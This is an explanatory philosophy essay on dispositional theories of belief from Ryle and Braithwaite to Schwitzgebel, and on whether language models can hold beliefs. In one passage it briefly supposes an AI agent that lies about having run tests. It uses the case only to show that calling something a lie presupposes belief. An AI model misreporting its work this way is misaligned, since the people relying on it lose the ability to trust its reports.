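# Dispositional theories of belief from Ryle to Schwitzgebel, their standard objections, and language models

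## What does it mean to call belief a disposition?

Dispositional theories of belief hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak, think and feel in certain ways, whatever inner mechanisms produce those dispositions. Someone who believes that it is raining tends to take an umbrella, to say yes when asked whether it is wet out, and to feel surprised if the street turns out to be dry. On these theories, the belief is that pattern of tendencies and not a separate state underlying it.

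Most people associate the dispositional view of belief with the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle and his book *The Concept of Mind* (1949). R. B. Braithwaite, a British philosopher of science, had defended a version in 1932–33. The American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus published hers in 1990, and Eric Schwitzgebel, of the University of California, Riverside, has been developing another since about 2000. They disagree about which tendencies make up a belief and whether talk of behavior could in principle replace talk of belief. Philosophers conducted most of this debate with humans in mind, and occasionally dogs or imagined Martians. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are newer candidates for having beliefs. They produce fluent statements about almost anything, but it is unclear whether they believe any of them.

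### Propositions, attitudes and dispositions

Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than everyday English does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be true. This requires no doubt or pondering, and many beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk. People believe propositions, and a proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. The letter P stands for any proposition. A propositional attitude is a stance toward P, and people can take different stances toward the same P. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, someone else fears it, and a third person believes it.

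To have a disposition is to be apt to respond in a certain way when a certain condition holds. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) gives the general form: if condition C holds, object O will enter (or is likely to enter) state S. The arrival of C is the trigger, and O's entering S is the manifestation. For salt's solubility, the trigger is contact with water and the manifestation is dissolving. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if nobody ever opens the jar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) makes the general point that nothing an object actually does seems to be necessary for it to have its dispositions.

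Solubility shows itself in one way, but other dispositions have several manifestations. The Gifford lecture *The Dispositional Analysis* treats a disposition of this second kind as equivalent to a series of conditional statements. To call a rubber band elastic, for example, is to say that it would return to its length if stretched, to its shape if bent, and so on. Dispositions that show themselves in many different kinds of response are called multi-track, and belief must be one of these if it is a disposition at all. It need not last long, as when a motorist in the lecture's example believes for a second or two on a hot afternoon that there is water on the road ahead, then recognizes a mirage.

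### What a sleeper believes

People keep their beliefs while they sleep. The Gifford lecturer had believed since his schooldays that Rome was founded in 753 BC, though he had thought of it only occasionally. If believing were a mental event, he would have lost this belief, and most of his others, every night.

Philosophers therefore distinguish occurrent belief, in which a thought is currently in mind, from standing or dispositional belief, which persists when the thought is not. Dispositionalists and their opponents both accept this distinction, so it doesn't by itself establish dispositionalism. A philosopher who thinks beliefs are items stored in the mind can say that the sleeper's belief is in storage. An older tradition, which the lecture traces through Locke, Hume and Newman, holds that believing is fundamentally an experience or act of assent. On this view, the sleeper "believes" only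 in the derivative sense that he would have the experience if the subject came up.

The dispositionalist makes the stronger claim that the word "believe" has no other use. "Fear", by contrast, can refer to a disposition or a feeling. A person can have a fear of adders while living in a country without them, and can also feel fear when an adder crosses the path. On the dispositional account, belief is only a disposition. When the thought about Rome comes to mind, it is a manifestation of the belief and not itself a belief, just as dissolving is a manifestation of solubility and not itself solubility.

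According to the lecture, if belief is a disposition, nobody can inspect it directly, only its manifestations. When we say that someone believes P, we are therefore making an inductive hypothesis about one person over a limited period, and the believer knows this only as indirectly as anyone else does. Many readers will resist this conclusion, since people usually seem able to say what they think without first gathering evidence about themselves.

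### The rival theories

Representationalism is the main rival to dispositionalism. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, defines it as the view that believing P requires an inner representation with suitable content that plays a certain causal role in the person's thinking. Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and stores a record of this in memory. Days later, a video about molluscs brings the record back, and the record causes Kai to mention the fact to a daughter. In the American philosopher Jerry Fodor's version, the record is a sentence in an inner "language of thought". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief, a majority of contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept most of the representationalist picture.

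Interpretationists, most famously Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system believes P if ascribing that belief is part of the best interpretation of its behavior. For example, physics could in principle predict each of Heddy's movements as she boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, but only someone who credits her with the belief that a hurricane may be coming will see what the movements have in common. Like dispositionalists, interpretationists disregard inner structure, but they consider only behavior that an outsider can observe. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science groups both views under Schwitzgebel's label "superficialism".

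Functionalism is more a framework that several of the other theories can adopt than a fourth competitor. A functionalist holds that a mental state is the kind it is because of its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other states. The usual comparison is to a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and use tape or lasers, but is a hard drive because of what it does in a computer. Fodor combined functionalism with representationalism, and Dennett combined it with interpretationism.

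Dispositionalism can be a form of functionalism too. Functionalists have thought that two kinds of causal relation are typical of belief. Backward-looking relations concern what causes the belief. For example, looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red, and thinking about premises one accepts typically causes belief in what obviously follows. Forward-looking relations concern what the belief causes. For example, a person who believes that an action will bring about something she wants typically forms the intention to do it, and a person who believes P typically asserts P when conditions favor sincerity. A dispositionalist of this kind defines belief only by the forward-looking relations. She can agree that looking at red shirts causes beliefs about red shirts, but she denies that having such a cause is part of what makes a state a belief.

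The restriction matters for anything with an unusual history. In *The Fundamental Argument for Dispositionalism about Belief* (2023), Schwitzgebel imagines a conscious robot that comes off the production line with a complete set of dispositions to act, reason and feel, including a readiness to say that the Earth is roughly spherical. It did not acquire this readiness from evidence or testimony. Schwitzgebel counts the robot as a believer, but a functionalist who requires beliefs to have the usual causes would have to hesitate.

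The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two caveats to this reduction of dispositionalism to functionalism. First, functionalists usually say that a belief causes the behavior that manifests it, but Ryle did not think that dispositions cause their manifestations, so his view does not fit this kind of functionalism. Second, functionalists usually expect facts about mental states, taken together, to reduce to facts about sensory input and outward behavior. A liberal dispositionalist, who counts dispositions to feel and to infer as relevant to belief, may not commit to this second reduction.

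### Rudolfo

The same encyclopedia entry describes a case on which the theories disagree. Rudolfo, an alien of unknown constitution, arrives by spacecraft and settles in the United States as a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic Party activist. His behavior is normal by human standards, and would be in other circumstances too. It seems natural to say that he believes that a field goal is worth three points and that federal tax returns are normally due on April 15. Suppose, though, that he has no sentences in a language of thought, no inner representations of the right sort, and perhaps not even a brain.

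Dispositionalists say that Rudolfo believes these things regardless. Interpretationists agree, since no interpretation of his conduct is better than one that includes the beliefs. For functionalists, the answer depends on whether Rudolfo has states that stand in the right causal relations, whatever those states are made of. Representationalists must either deny that he has the beliefs or reply that the case is impossible, because nothing could behave like that without representations.

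Even if the reply is correct, representations might be necessary for belief only because they are necessary for the behavior, in which case the pattern of behavior is still more fundamental. Schwitzgebel supports this point with his own example of an alien, Breana, who lacks the required representations but has the conscious experience and behavior of a believer. She says that microbes live beneath the ice of Europa, pictures slime when she says it, and would send a probe there. If representationalists allow that she is possible, they must deny belief to someone who plainly seems to have it. If they insist that anyone with her dispositions necessarily represents, then in Schwitzgebel's view representing just is having those dispositions, and the two theories no longer differ. In his reverse case, Breana has a stored representation of P but never assents to P, plans on it or feels surprise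 when it proves false. Few people would insist that she believes P.

A reader who commented on Schwitzgebel's essay replied that if dispositions and representations always come together, dispositionalism could just as well be the theory that collapses into the other. The same reader pointed to dolphins, which look and live like fish but turn out not to be fish once someone learns what is inside them. Schwitzgebel granted that people could choose to classify by deep structure, but predicted that they won't do so for belief, just as they have kept the everyday boundaries of "fruit" and "butterflies" instead of those biologists would draw. That is a fair reply, but it makes the argument depend partly on a prediction about how people will want to use a word. The cases of Rudolfo and Breana show clearly what the disagreement is about, but they are weaker as evidence for one side.

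### The shortest analysis

The shortest dispositional analysis that anyone could write down uses a single trigger and a single manifestation:

S believes P if and only if S would assert P when asked.

Being disposed to assert P when asked is neither necessary nor sufficient for believing P. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong would not have said so when asked, and a liar would assert P without believing it.

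Physical objects raise similar problems for the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on dispositions discusses. On this analysis, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C held. But a fragile glass in thick packing would survive a blow, because the packing masks its fragility, much as fear masks the Muscovite's opinion. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, yet it would end up in pieces after a knock if a man who hates the sound of styrofoam were nearby to tear it apart. He makes the dish mimic fragility, as the liar mimics belief. In a third example, a device senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead wire and makes the wire live at that moment. A question can similarly produce the belief it is meant to test for. A person who has never considered whether 17 times 3 is 51 may do the sum on hearing the question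 and say yes, but it would be odd to conclude that she believed it all along.

The natural repair is to list excusing conditions, which explain a missing response without counting against the belief. In Schwitzgebel's example, Joe believes there is beer in his fridge and will say so if he hears the question, understands the language, is physically able to answer and hasn't decided to lie. Philosophers who tie belief closely to what a person judges or sincerely says still rely on such conditions. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* quotes one who restricts the claim to normal, cooperative subjects with no motive to deceive. But "cooperative" and "decided to lie" already describe a mind, so a theorist who hopes to define belief by behavior alone cannot use them. However well the conditions work for speech, the analysis still ignores what people do, which can conflict with what they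 say, as when a man says the ice is safe but refuses to step on it.

### What a language model is

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in a sequence of text fragments, called the context, and gives a probability for each fragment that could come next. A program samples one fragment according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the function again, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. In pretraining, engineers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting how text continues, using an enormous body of text whose many writers contradict one another. Further training pushes the model toward replies that human raters prefer or that pass automatic checks. In a chat system, the developer usually places instructions in the context before the user's words. A language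 agent also uses the model's output to plan and carry out actions, through software tools, in a simulated world or with a robot. A company can run the same weights in many conversations at once, usually without changing them. An instance is the weights together with one conversation or context, and "the model believes P" may be a claim about the weights or about an instance.

The question of whether language models have beliefs arises because people already talk as if they do. To lie, as the word is usually understood, is to assert something one believes to be false, intending to deceive. To be mistaken is to believe something false. So a programmer who complains that an agent lied about having run the tests, or a user who says that a chatbot was mistaken about a date, presupposes that the system believed something. If it has no beliefs, its false sentence may do just as much harm, but the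 system neither lied nor was mistaken.

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the older literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only if one was dispositionalist enough, or only in a derivative sense. Language models may qualify under other theories as well, because their internal representations may prove complex enough. On the one-line analysis they would qualify far too easily, since developers train them to answer questions with assertions. They would also have contradictory beliefs, because one instance may assert P when asked while another instance of the same weights, after a different conversation, may deny it.

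## Did Ryle deny that beliefs are inner states?

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) aimed to replace a picture of the mind in which believing is a private event. He traced this picture chiefly to Descartes and called it the official doctrine or the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine, a name he admitted was deliberately abusive. He counted speech, action, inference, imagination and feeling among the ways a belief shows itself, and never held that believing something is just being disposed to say it when asked.

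According to the doctrine, each person lives two parallel lives: a bodily life in space that anyone can watch, and a mental life outside space that only that person can watch. "Believe" must then stand for an episode in the mental life, or for a tendency to have such episodes, so nobody else can check whether a person believes something. Yet teachers, magistrates and friends constantly say what other people believe, and they are generally right and know how to correct themselves when wrong.

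### The category mistake

Ryle thought the doctrine rested on a category mistake, which means treating something as belonging to one logical type when it belongs to another. In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries, laboratories and offices, and then asks where the University is. He assumes that the University is another such institution, when it is only the way they are organized. On Ryle's view, someone who watches a skater test the ice, turn back and warn her friends makes the same mistake if he then asks where to find her belief that the ice is thin.

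The comparison explains the charge but doesn't prove it. A person who has watched a car accelerate and brake can sensibly ask where the engine is, and a representationalist thinks a belief is more like the engine than like the University. Ryle knew he needed more than illustrations, and he promised to derive absurd consequences from the doctrine. He also left most of his opponents unnamed, so readers can fairly ask whether anyone held the doctrine in so crude a form. *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* defends him on this point by arguing that he was after errors just beneath the surface of reflective thought. Everyone can scoff at these errors once they are out in the open, but few people avoid them.

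### The regress argument

One of the absurd consequences is an infinite regress in explaining intelligent action. Suppose that acting intelligently always means first considering a proposition about what to do and then carrying it out. A hero who swims out to save a drowning man must then have consulted some moral rule before he jumped in. But people can consider propositions well or badly, and his reflection would have been silly if he had called to mind a cooking recipe. So his considering must itself be intelligent, and by the original assumption it needs an earlier act of considering how best to reflect, which needs an earlier one still. Nobody can complete an endless series of thoughts before jumping in, so some intelligent acts must not be preceded by an intelligent act of thought.

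More rules would not help, because rules are general and someone has to apply them to the case at hand. A soldier does not become a shrewd commander just by endorsing the principles of Clausewitz. Ryle concluded that an act is intelligent because of how the person does it, not because of a mental act that came before it.

The regress argument is about skill, but it affects belief too. It removes one reason for thinking that a skater who steers around the middle of the pond must first have told herself that the ice is thin. It does not show that nothing inside her guides the steering. The regress starts only if she has to consider the inner item intelligently, so a record in memory that guides her automatically would not start it. The argument therefore works against philosophers who identify believing with inner acts of assent, and much less well against a representationalist like Fodor.

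Ryle distinguishes intelligent from unintelligent performances by what else the performer does and would do, rather than by a hidden act. A parrot might squawk "Socrates is mortal" just after someone states premises that entail it, but nobody would call the parrot logical. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's-eye by skill or luck, we look at his later shots, his past record and the advice he gives his neighbor. When a drunkard makes a brilliant chess move, we ask whether he could explain it and whether he would make it again in the same position.

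### Licences to infer

Questions about what someone would do call for dispositional statements, which Ryle thought license inferences rather than report anything now going on in the thing described. To call glass brittle is to say that it would fly into fragments if something struck or strained it. Ryle likened such statements to laws of nature, which he compared to season tickets because they allow people to move from one fact to another, for example from a patient's disease to the presence of certain bacteria. "John Doe knows French" works similarly but applies to only one man. It allows people to infer, from the fact that Doe has read a telegram in French, that he understood it. Dispositional statements can apply for a short or long time. They are also vague, so nobody withdraws the statement about Doe because he fails to respond in French when he is asleep, drunk or in a panic.

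Ryle expected the objection that something hidden must make an inference ticket valid, just as trains need rails. He answered that the only evidence for the hidden process is the successful predictions it is supposed to justify. If ordinary inferences need rails, then the inference to those rails needs rails of its own, and so on without end. This is a good reply to someone who thinks we need to know of a hidden process before we may predict anything, but it has no force against a chemist who explains brittleness by the structure of glass, because she has evidence of the structure besides the shattering.

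### The skater on thin ice

Ryle called brittleness and the habit of smoking single-track dispositions because they show themselves in nearly the same way every time. Human dispositions are usually much more varied. Jane Austen had to show the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice* acting, speaking, thinking and feeling in many situations to convey her particular kind of pride, because that pride did not consist in any single type of reaction.

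Believing is multi-track in this way, and Ryle thought philosophers had gone wrong by looking for one special act, often called "judging", in which a belief shows itself. A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. It would be absurd to suppose that he also performs a separate activity called "solicitoring", and to conclude that he must do it in secret because nobody ever sees it.

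Ryle's main example is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. To believe this is to tell oneself and others so without hesitation, agree when others say it, object when they deny it, and draw consequences from it. The believer also tends to skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents, and warn other skaters. These reactions have little in common except what Ryle called a "propositional hook": a description of each would include the phrase "thin ice".

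When a person's reactions conflict, what he says counts for no more than his other reactions. A skater may insist to other people and to himself that the ice will hold, but he still shows his doubts if he stays at the edge of the pond, won't let his children skate in the middle and keeps glancing at the life-belts.

Several items on Ryle's thin-ice list need not be outward behavior. A skater can silently tell herself that the ice is thin, conclude that the race will have to be canceled without announcing it, and picture a friend falling through. Ryle added that the believer is prone to have certain feelings, which need not be visible either. Schwitzgebel, whose account was inspired by Ryle's, sorts the dispositions that go with a belief into three kinds, all of which appear on Ryle's list: behavioral, phenomenal (to have certain experiences) and cognitive (to enter other mental states, for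 example by drawing conclusions).

### Was Ryle a behaviorist?

Philosophical behaviorism, also called logical or analytical behaviorism, is the view that statements about minds can be replaced by statements about what people outwardly do and would do. Many philosophers have read Ryle this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports the common view that he proposed behaviorism to replace Descartes's dualism, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ryle, Gilbert (1900–76)* (2017) notes that his views earned him the description "logical behaviourist". The standard objection that dispositionalism is circular likewise assumes that dispositionalists want to reduce belief to outward behavior. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on belief traces this objection back at least to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm in 1957.

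Some passages support this reading. Ryle wrote that when we describe people as exercising qualities of mind, we refer to their overt acts and utterances, not to hidden episodes that cause them. In his last chapter he argued that actions, utterances, facial expressions and gestures are the only things psychologists should study. He also credited the behaviorist movement in psychology with helping to expose the official doctrine as a myth.

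Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, argues that Ryle was not a behaviorist. Dispositionalism amounts to behaviorism only if the only dispositions that matter are dispositions to behave, and Ryle included other kinds. Ryle predicted that readers would call his book behaviorist and thought the label would be harmless. Owens thinks the label did harm, because philosophers concluded that dispositionalism had failed along with behaviorism.

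The thin-ice list supports Owens on belief. It includes feelings and imaginings, which a philosopher who wanted to reduce belief to outward behavior should have left out. Even the outward items, such as skating "warily" and "objecting", describe a mind at work, and Ryle thought that spelling out a disposition of this sort in full would take an endless series of conditional statements. He also said explicitly that he was not denying that mental processes occur, and gave doing long division and making a joke as examples.

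Ryle attached little importance to whether thinking is private, and a defender of the behaviorist reading could cite this as support. He held that people learn to talk to themselves silently only after they have learned to talk aloud, and that a boy who does a sum on paper is thinking just as much as a boy who does it in his head. These claims imply that thinking need not be silent, but they don't make silent speech a kind of outward behavior. Ryle comes closest to behaviorism in his view that we find out what people believe mostly by observing what they say and do, though his view of what believing consists in is broader.

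### Why a belief is not a cause

Ryle accepted that people have inner events but denied that a belief is one of them, or that it causes the behavior that manifests it. He developed the point about causes for motives, and he put "believe" in roughly the same family of words. We ask why someone believes something, just as we ask why he wants to tie a certain knot, whereas we ask how he knows something, just as we ask how he ties the knot.

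Ryle thought that when a man boasts to a stranger out of vanity, no pang of vanity causes the boast, because such pangs are a fiction. The argument for a pang is that vanity is a disposition, dispositions are not events, and some event must have caused the boast. Ryle agreed that dispositions are not events. But "the vain man never feels vain", he wrote, and if there were such a feeling, the vain man would be the first to recognize his vanity instead of the last. Ryle added that nobody could show that a pang caused the boast, since a thousand other things were happening at the same moment.

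Ryle's alternative relies on two uses of the word "because". A glass broke because a stone hit it, and it also broke because it was brittle. The stone's impact is a cause, whereas being brittle means being the kind of thing that breaks when a stone hits it. Vanity explains the boast as brittleness explains the breakage, and meeting the stranger caused the boast. Similarly, a creak may cause the skater to turn back at a particular moment, while her belief that the ice is thin makes turning back the sort of thing she would do.

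Owens defends much of Ryle's position but thinks Ryle went too far here. In his view, ascribing a disposition can give a causal explanation without picking out an inner state that does the causing. Whether either kind of explanation is good enough is a separate dispute. Ryle did deny that beliefs are inner states, if "inner state" means a conscious episode or a hidden cause of behavior. He did not deny that something in the skater's brain keeps her dispositions in place. He wanted to clarify how we use words like "believe", and he left the study of the brain to others.

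### The list applied to language models

Ryle was writing about the words we use for people, although he thought the boundary between people and other animals was blurred in places. But his tests for belief concern what a candidate tends to do, not what it is made of, so we can apply them to a language model. The table shows which reactions to thin ice are available to a model that only produces text and to one that controls a body or tools. "Available" means that the model can produce reactions of that kind, but experiments would have to test whether a particular model produces them reliably.

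| Reaction | Text only | With a body or tools |
|---|---|---|
| Telling others, agreeing, objecting | Available | Available |
| Drawing consequences | Available in writing | Available in writing and in action |
| Telling oneself | Available as written reasoning before a reply | The same |
| Warning people | Available, to whoever reads the text | Available, also through alarms or messages |
| Skating warily | Only as a description | Available to a robot; a software agent can close the rink |
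| Imagining disasters | Only as a description, so far as anyone can tell | The same |
| Shuddering | Only as a description | A robot could tremble |
| Feeling afraid | Absent, if feelings are bodily sensations | Unknown |

A text-only model can write that it would keep to the edge of the pond, or that the thought of the ice makes it shudder. However many such sentences it writes, they are further cases of telling people things, and add nothing to the parts of the list about skating warily and shuddering. The written reasoning that many models produce before they answer has a better claim to count. Ryle would not disqualify it just because other people can read it, as he did not disqualify the boy's sum on paper. But he insisted that a person can babble silently as well as aloud, so the reasoning would have to be connected to what the model goes on to say.

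Ryle's parrot falls short because it could not draw the conclusion from other premises or object to a bad argument. Current language models can often do both, so the comparison is less damaging to them than it may look. A text-only model is more vulnerable to the example of the skater who says that the ice will hold but stays at the edge. The skater's movements show that he doesn't believe what he says, and the model has no movements. But what a model writes later can similarly conflict with what it said earlier. Suppose a user mentions that the ice on a pond is thin and later asks for a plan for a children's skating party there. A model that agrees the ice is thin but plans a relay race across the middle has failed in much the same way as the skater.

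A robot body would let a language model perform the missing actions, but not every cautious movement would count as the model's. If a separate balance controller slows the robot whenever the surface flexes, the slowing is more like a reflex, such as blinking, than an expression of what the language model takes to be true. And if engineers made the robot tremble near thin ice, the trembling would reproduce the movement of a shudder but not necessarily the fear.

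One might reply that a text-only model already has the disposition to move warily and merely lacks a body to show it, like a paralyzed skater. In discussing the word "can," Ryle distinguishes John Doe, who can swim because he has learned and not forgotten, from Richard Roe, who "can" swim only in the sense that he could learn. If a text-only model would steer a robot around thin ice as soon as someone connected the two, it is like Doe, and there is some reason to think it has the disposition now. If it would need further training first, it is like Roe and has only the capacity to acquire the disposition.

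Ryle's account also helps when one instance of a model asserts P and another instance with the same weights denies it. An inference ticket can be short-term. "This instance believes that the ice is thin" may support good predictions for the rest of a conversation, even if no similar statement about the weights would be reliable.

Ryle gives no way to decide how much of the list a believer needs. He wrote that we should not be satisfied that people believe the earth is round unless we found them "inferring, imagining, saying and doing a great number of other things". By that standard, a model that only produces text has a weak claim to believe that the ice is thin, and one that also acts on it has a stronger claim. But the skaters Ryle had in mind could do everything on the list, so he never addressed whether something that does all of it except imagine and feel is an incomplete believer or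 not a believer at all.

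## Is believing a readiness to act as if something were true?

Years before Ryle drew up his list of dispositions, Braithwaite proposed in "The Nature of Believing" (1932–33) the simpler idea that anyone who believes P is disposed to act as if P were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this one disposition may cover the more specific ones philosophers mention, such as agreeing with P, showing surprise if P proves false and relying on P in one's plans. It counts Braithwaite and Marcus among the prominent defenders of traditional dispositionalism, the view that believing P is having certain dispositions to outward behavior.

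### Braithwaite's two conditions

The Gifford Lectures interpret Braithwaite as holding that a person is now believing P when she is entertaining P, meaning that she has it in mind, and is disposed to act as if P were true. People have to entertain P to assent to it, but another of the lectures points out that they also have to entertain it to reject it, doubt it or wonder about it. The disposition to act is therefore the condition that distinguishes the believer from the doubter.

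Braithwaite added that what counts as acting as if P were true depends on the person's needs. The lecturer illustrates this with a man who says he believes that coal gas and air form an explosive mixture. The man notices a peculiar smell at the cellar door, strikes a match, and causes an explosion. He may still have believed what he said, because if he wanted the insurance money, the belief would have given him a reason to strike the match. A neighbor with the same belief who wanted to keep his house would have opened a window, and neither man would have done anything if there had been no gas. The disposition therefore pairs different needs and circumstances with different actions, and no single action is essential to it.

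The requirement to entertain P rules out people who act as if P were true but have never thought of P. For centuries, many people ate as if a diet rich in vitamins were good for them. They could not have believed this, because nobody had the concept of a vitamin.

The requirement that a believer be entertaining P is too strict as stated, because people can believe that Rome was founded on a certain date while asleep, when they are not entertaining it. Braithwaite was mainly analyzing something like occurrent belief. The lecturer therefore prefers a more radical version, which requires only that the person has entertained P at some time. Even this may be too strict. Someone who walks through a doorway without ever having considered whether there is a floor beyond it seems to believe that there is one.

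Braithwaite's proposal had a long history. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had linked belief to preparedness to act in the mid-nineteenth century, and the American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce developed the idea. In a 1908 manuscript, transcribed on FromThePage, Peirce describes a man who wants to shape his whole life by the hypothesis that there is a God. To be thoroughly prepared to shape one's conduct by a proposition, Peirce wrote, is "neither more nor less than the state of mind called Believing". The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey thought it essential to any belief that we draw conclusions from it and act on it. His *Truth and Probability* (1926), published in a collection that Braithwaite edited, ties the strength of a belief to how far the believer is prepared to act on it.

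### The meaning of "as if"

The phrase "act as if P were true" is hard to explain without using the concept of belief, which would make the definition circular. The natural explanation is that a person acts as someone who believes P would. For example, a man who takes his umbrella acts as if it will rain because people take umbrellas when they believe it will rain.

We might say instead that a person who believes P acts as would be appropriate if P were true. The lecturer tests this on the proposition that Vladivostok is a large town. Most people who believe it would be doing what they are doing now even if Vladivostok were a tiny village. The obvious repair, that they would act on the proposition if it became relevant to something they were doing, also fails. A man who firmly believes that toadstools are poisonous may eat one at breakfast because he takes it for a mushroom. His belief about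 toadstools is highly relevant to his breakfast, but he doesn't know that. He acts on P only when he *believes* that P is relevant, so the repaired definition of belief would have to include belief itself.

The lecturer's solution draws on Ramsey. When we come to believe P, we add it to our stock of premises. To believe P is then to have P in this stock and to be disposed to use it in practical reasoning, which ends in a decision to act. For example, a woman who wants to visit a village ten miles away believes that the bus will be crowded. She might get to the bus station early, cycle, ask a motorist for a lift or set off on foot. The same premise could lead to any of these very different actions. The man at breakfast still has his premise about toadstools, but he lacks the further premise that there is a toadstool on his plate.

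The lecturer sees no circularity in this version. It does avoid the word "believe", but it is no longer about outward behavior alone, since reasoning from a premise is something a mind does. This would bother a behaviorist more than a liberal dispositionalist. The theory also becomes a form of representationalism if P is in the "stock" because the person has a stored record of it. A dispositionalist should instead treat the stock as a figure of speech and say that P is "in" it just when the person would use P as a premise if the occasion arose.

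### Beliefs on which nothing hangs

Many beliefs never lead to any action. An American who never travels may believe that Nice has at least one church. The Gifford lecturer believed, on the authority of geologists, that a land bridge once joined Britain to the Continent. A paleontologist with this belief might look for fossils on the seabed off Dover, but the lecturer never had occasion to act on it.

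Braithwaite can reply that the American would act on his belief if he were in Nice and needed a church, just as salt in a sealed jar would dissolve if it got wet. The lecturer accepts this but thinks it leaves a serious problem. If only actions are good evidence of belief, nobody, including the believer, can find out that someone has a belief that has never led to action. Yet the lecturer had no doubt that he believed in the land bridge.

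Counting speech as a kind of action would help the theory, since the man who believes in the land bridge would readily tell people about it. But part of the theory's appeal is that it treats what people do as better evidence of their beliefs than what they say, as with Ryle's skater who insists that the ice will hold. A defender might count only natural, unguarded speech. The lecturer answers that we usually decide whether a man is speaking naturally by asking whether he is saying what he really believes, which makes this definition circular too.

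He also points out that saying P is different from acting on P. Someone who remarks that it is going to rain may only be expressing a belief, but when he takes his umbrella, he is using the same proposition as a premise. This suggests a better reply about idle beliefs than the lecturer considers. Suppose a quizmaster offers him a hundred pounds for the right answer to whether Britain was ever joined to the Continent. By saying yes, he would be using P as a premise to try to win the money. A quiz can give almost any belief consequences for action, and a person can usually tell what answer he would give without taking part.

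The reply answers the objection that idle beliefs cannot be detected, but it does not explain why people want them. In his 1970 doctoral thesis on belief, Anthony O'Hear argues that Braithwaite's conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient, and criticizes behaviorism for reducing speculative concerns to practical ones. The lecturer similarly thinks that we form beliefs partly because we want to know how things are, whether or not the knowledge is useful. A defender of Braithwaite could agree, since people may have many motives for acquiring a disposition.

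### Acting on an assumption

People also act as if P were true without believing it. One of the lecturer's teachers at Oxford, a sensible man, once bet on a horse because its name was Aristotle, though he had no opinion about whether it would win. In the familiar story, King Canute ordered the incoming tide to go back because he disbelieved his courtiers' claim that he ruled the sea and wanted to refute it.

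Philosophers use the word "acceptance" for taking P as a premise for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. A lawyer may prepare a defense on the assumption that her client is innocent, and an engineer may design a bridge for a heavier load than he expects it to carry. A scientist may use a theory to plan experiments while believing only that it is correct about observable facts. If believing P were just being disposed to use P in practical reasoning, all of these people would seem to believe the premises they use.

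One way to deal with these cases is to look for another proposition the person does believe. The engineer believes that the load might be heavier than expected, and he wants a margin of safety. Canute believed that the sea would ignore him, and he wanted his courtiers to see it. The lecturer agrees that Canute's behavior can be described this way, but thinks this shows how ambiguous the test is, because the same action fits both P and its denial.

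That is a strong objection to judging a belief by one action, but the theory concerns a disposition that covers many actions. Someone who really believed that he ruled the sea would also be willing to build his palace below the high-water mark. The lawyer's assumption guides her in court, but probably not when she decides whether to lend her client money. A person who accepts P relies on it for a limited purpose and can set it aside, whereas a believer relies on it whenever it seems relevant. The difference is one of degree, since a lawyer who never set the assumption aside would be hard to distinguish from someone who believed her client. There are also exceptions, because a person who panics may fail to act on something he believes. The man in the cellar may have panicked, which a dispositional theory would treat as an excusing condition.

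The distinction matters for language models because so much of what they do follows from instructions. If a user writes "assume the bridge is closed" and asks for a route, a model that plans a detour has acted as if the bridge were closed, but this is poor evidence that it believes the bridge is closed. Its behavior when the instruction no longer applies would be better evidence, such as its answer when the user asks whether an ambulance can cross the bridge now.

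### When the only output is text

Researchers can observe a great deal of output from language models, but it is not obvious that any of it is action. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a simple question-answering system has no beliefs "properly speaking". In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and Bob says Burundi. She then gets the same answer from BOT, a fictional system built on a language model. It would be natural for her to say that both of them knew.

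Shanahan first considers the bare model, which only predicts how a sequence of words is likely to continue. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow the words "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A model may also predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact to know. Some sequences express propositions and others don't, and Shanahan thinks this difference matters to the people who use the model but not to the model. He grants that training may produce surprising mechanisms inside it, but whatever these are, the bare model cannot check its words against anything outside the text. He accepts that it "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does.

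BOT as a whole is a better candidate for having beliefs, because it at least takes part in conversations, but Shanahan thinks it still falls short. In his view, nothing can have beliefs about the world we share unless it can revise them in response to evidence from that world. Bob can do this by looking for himself, consulting a book, asking someone who knows, or arguing with friends, but BOT can do none of these things.

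In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan rejects the conclusion some readers drew from this, that language models are "just" predictors of the next word and so could never have beliefs. He asks when it is appropriate to use the word "belief", which he thinks was originally used to make sense of creatures that find things out and change what they do. A person asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can go and look, but a chatbot can't. There is less need for caution in using the word as engineers give a system more abilities, first to take in images, then to fetch web pages or run code, and finally to control a robot or a figure in a virtual world.

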